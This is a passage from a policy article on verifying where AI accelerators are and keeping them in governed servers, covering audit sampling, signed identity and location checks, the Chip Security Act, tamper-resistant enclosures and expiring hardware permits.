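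Repairs also leave positions empty. If each of the 270 to 670 accelerators that need repair every month is away for a month, 1.7% to 4.2% of positions are empty at any time. An inspector making 299 checks would find about 5 to 13 gaps even if nobody had moved any accelerators to unmanaged servers, and would have to trace each missing accelerator.

Advance notice of an audit could also give an owner time to put the accelerators back. If two technicians can reinstall one board a day, 20 technicians with five working days' notice could restore 50 boards, or 400 accelerators. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the March version of the Chip Security Act lists "periodic" audits but does not require random or short-notice ones, which are standard in nuclear inspections.

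The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, would probably run such inspections for exported chips. It struggles with its existing checks because of a small budget and outdated technology, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the think tank IAPS.

### Identifying the accelerator

The sampling formula assumes that the inspector always recognizes a gap. If an inspector notices a missing or substituted accelerator only with probability d, the chance of finding at least one becomes

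1 − (1 − df)^s

Suppose 1% of accelerators are missing, and d is the chance that checking a missing accelerator reveals its absence. If d is 50%, 299 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one missing accelerator, compared with 95% if d is 100%. If d is zero, no number of checks will help.

An inspector who reads only the label on the chassis is in that position, because the genuine chassis stays behind when an owner moves a baseboard. The inspector has to identify the accelerator itself:

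1. After arriving, the inspector chooses positions at random from the registry's list.
2. A technician opens the server so that the inspector can see the accelerators, and disconnects it from all networks so that nobody can forward the test to an accelerator elsewhere.
3. The inspector sends each chosen accelerator a new random number, and the accelerator signs it.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the accelerator's identity against the registry.

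The last step also catches an owner who replaces a removed accelerator with a cheaper one, or who moves a few genuine boards from server to server ahead of the inspector. Older accelerators that cannot sign anything would need a physical check of their serial numbers, which is slower and easier to fool.

### Location checks that the chip answers

An accelerator can also help to show where it is, whatever server it is in. In a ping-based check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip is at most

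ct/2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. According to Transformer, developers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100s.

An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. As the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out, a delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which would look suspicious. The article also argues that the method protects privacy because it can confirm a location without sending any other data.

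The cost of this remedy should be modest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, because the chips already have the necessary communication hardware. Nvidia would have to sign that update.

A study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed whether five kinds of method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, one of three types of geolocation, met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of the study, explained the results to Tavenner in October 2026.

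CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods that passed. Physical inspections found no more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. Feldgoise nevertheless said that ping-based checks have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

These results are about chips smuggled abroad. For an owner avoiding a BMC rule, the ranking could easily be reversed, because a ping cannot show whether a chip is in a governed server or an unmanaged one in the same building. To distinguish two servers a metre apart, the reply would have to be timed to within about 7 nanoseconds, and a chip takes far longer than that to compute a signature. A nightly roll call looks much like the inventory software that failed CSET's security test, so someone would still have to inspect the servers.

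Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection about smuggling. A GPU at the same location in Singapore could be serving an American company or be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. Supporters reply that location checks only have to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive. This reply works for smuggling, where the chip's country often determines whether a law was broken. It works less well for BMC rules, which an owner can break without moving the chip to another city.

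**GPU fingerprints.** A ping-based check also fails if someone copies the chip's secret key, because the owner could leave a small computer with the key in the approved city and take the accelerator anywhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, the prototype recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

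Identifying accelerators by fingerprint would be harder if there were millions of them. If two random GPUs had a one in 10,000 chance of having matching fingerprints, one GPU could rarely be passed off as another specific GPU. But searching a registry of a million GPUs for an unknown fingerprint would produce about 100 false matches. The fingerprint would also have to stay recognizable as the chip aged and after a move to a server with different power and cooling. Like a signature, it would identify the accelerator but not the server around it.

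### The state of the Chip Security Act

The US may soon require some of these checks for advanced AI chips that go abroad. The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose them, and the department could choose ping-based checks.

The bill has advanced as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on the move to add it and two other export-control measures to the act. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). Faisal writes that leaders in both chambers had already agreed and that Scott's approval was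 the last one needed. As of early December, the bill was close to passing but not yet law.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him during technical discussions that the company could certainly meet the requirements, though they never put that in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not comment when MIT Technology Review asked about this.

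Even if it passes, the act would do little about the removal of accelerators from governed servers. It is meant to detect chips that reach forbidden destinations, and it applies to chips abroad, so it would not cover an American company's domestic data centers. But it could create a registry of accelerators and a routine for checking them, which a later BMC rule could use.

### Preventing a removed accelerator from working

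The remedies described so far only produce evidence of removal, which does little to deter an owner whom nobody can punish. The table lists measures that would make removal harder or leave the accelerator unusable afterward.

| Measure | Chip maker's signature | New silicon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | Not needed | Not needed | Someone has to inspect it |
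| Enclosure that disables the accelerator when opened | Probably needed | Perhaps not | A false alarm destroys working hardware |
| Rule in the baseboard's controller (HMC) | Needed | Not needed | The controller is on a removable card |
| Module that runs only with an approved HMC | Needed | Possibly needed | Every replacement part needs approval |
| Permit that existing accelerator firmware checks | Needed | Not needed | Owners may refuse the update or attack the check |
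| Permit that dedicated security hardware checks | Needed | Needed | Years before it replaces older accelerators |

### Enclosures

An enclosure puts a physical barrier around the hardware. Petrie and Aarne consider barriers around a single chip, an accelerator's board, a tray or a whole rack. To protect a rule enforced through the BMC, the barrier has to surround the BMC as well as the accelerators. An enclosure around one module would protect the chip's secrets but would not keep the module in a governed server.

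A larger enclosure keeps more parts together, but technicians have to open it more often. If each accelerator needs a repair every two to five years, the intervals between openings are roughly as follows.

| What the enclosure surrounds | Does it hold the BMC? | Heat to remove | Average time between accelerator repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 module | No | 0.7 kW | 2 to 5 years |
| H100 baseboard | No, only the HMC | Up to 6.9 kW | 3 to 7.5 months |
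| GB200 compute tray | Yes | About 6.3 kW | 6 to 15 months |
| GB200 rack | Yes | About 120 kW | 10 to 25 days |

These intervals leave out faults in fans, cables, network cards and memory, so technicians would open real enclosures more often. Either an inspector attends each repair, or the operator leaves broken accelerators in place and accepts the lost capacity. A rack would have about 14 to 36 accelerator faults a year, so few operators could leave it sealed for long.

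Air-cooled servers are harder to enclose securely because they need large openings for airflow, and a tool may fit through them. Liquid-cooled servers are easier to enclose because most of the heat leaves through pipes, and the newest trays have no fans. An enclosure directly around the chip must also conduct heat well, or the accelerator will slow down.

Engineers have long experience with enclosures for much smaller devices. FIPS 140 is a US certification for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines had its highest rating. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. It is unclear whether any of the four would withstand an attack by a state, and their makers would have to adapt the designs to the size and heat of AI accelerators.

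Tamper-evident enclosures are simpler than enclosures that disable the hardware, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne also describe a battery-free design that derives a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the mesh changes these properties and destroys the key, so the accelerator can no longer prove its identity or decrypt data it needs. Deriving the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. If the data is firmware that all the accelerators share, one leaked copy could unlock them all.

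There seems to be no published price for an enclosure around an AI server. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers might accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with top-level support. At the prices used earlier, an eight-accelerator server costs $264,000, so a 5% increase would be $13,200.

False alarms could add to this. If a self-disabling enclosure had a one in 1,000 chance of triggering by mistake each year, a fleet of 2,000 servers would lose about two a year, or $528,000 worth of hardware.

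### Approved controllers and signed permits

A rule in the HMC would be much harder to escape if each module could not run without an approved card. A firmware update might add this check to existing modules, if their start-up hardware can perform it early enough. Otherwise, the check would require a new chip.

This would make repairs harder. A workshop that replaced an HMC would need an approved card, and if Nvidia also tied each module to a particular board, every swap would require new authorization, which the independent workshops in China could not get. A regulator enforcing export controls might welcome that, but a lawful owner would depend on Nvidia for as long as the hardware was in use.

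Enforcement through a signed permit does not depend on the server. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the manufacturer or a regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had received evidence of compliance. If inspectors found that an accelerator was missing, the issuer would refuse the next permit, and the accelerator would stop working when its current one expired, whatever server it was in.

An expiring permit is more reliable than a remote off-switch because the accelerator stops if no renewal arrives. An owner could defeat an off-switch by disconnecting the network so that the command never reaches the accelerator.

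The system for issuing permits could be small. If a million accelerators each received a one-week permit and renewed it halfway through, the issuer would sign two million permits a week, or about three a second. The issuer could be out of service for three and a half days before any accelerator stopped. Shorter permits would stop removed accelerators sooner but leave less time to fix an outage. The accelerator also needs a clock that the owner cannot set back or, failing that, firmware that counts operating hours or calculations.

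Manufacturers can repeat the permit check several times to make it harder to skip with a voltage disturbance. Owners of existing accelerators can avoid the check more simply, by declining the update that adds it and continuing to use old software. A permit requirement would therefore work best on new accelerators, which could ship with it.

### Security, reliability and abuse

Any mechanism that can stop an accelerator is a target for attackers. Someone who stole the permit issuer's key could grant permits to forbidden users, and someone who disrupted the issuer could eventually halt a large share of the world's AI hardware. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia as saying it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware" in its chips.

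Petrie and Aarne propose that outsiders audit an open design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also propose having processors from three manufacturers run the same instructions and act on a majority vote, so that one faulty or malicious part could not determine the result alone. They concede that extra suppliers may give a saboteur more ways to compromise the system.

A training job that uses thousands of accelerators can stop when one of them does, so it would be expensive if the mechanism stopped accelerators by mistake, even rarely. An operator could reduce the harm by renewing permits early and keeping spare accelerators. The manufacturer could also make an accelerator slow down for a few days before it stops, which would give the owner time to correct an error but would also let a cheating owner use it for those extra days.

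The hardest objection to answer is that whoever controls the permits could abuse them. A government could, for example, cut off a foreign rival for reasons unrelated to safety. Petrie and Aarne would allow changes to the rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approved. Permits could work the same way. If any three of five parties could issue a permit, two acting together could neither cut anyone off nor license a forbidden job. This depends on choosing five parties who are unlikely to collude, and states might never agree on them.

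Supporters of the Chip Security Act respond to the same fear by pointing to the bill's limits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a provision that the act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." Critics have some reason to worry about later expansion, because IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early case for location checks, suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places. The provision does not stop manufacturers from adding such controls voluntarily or Congress from passing another law. But if it remains in the final text, the Commerce Department could not use the act to require permits, so separate legislation would be needed to require the remedy that remains most effective after a chip is removed from a server.
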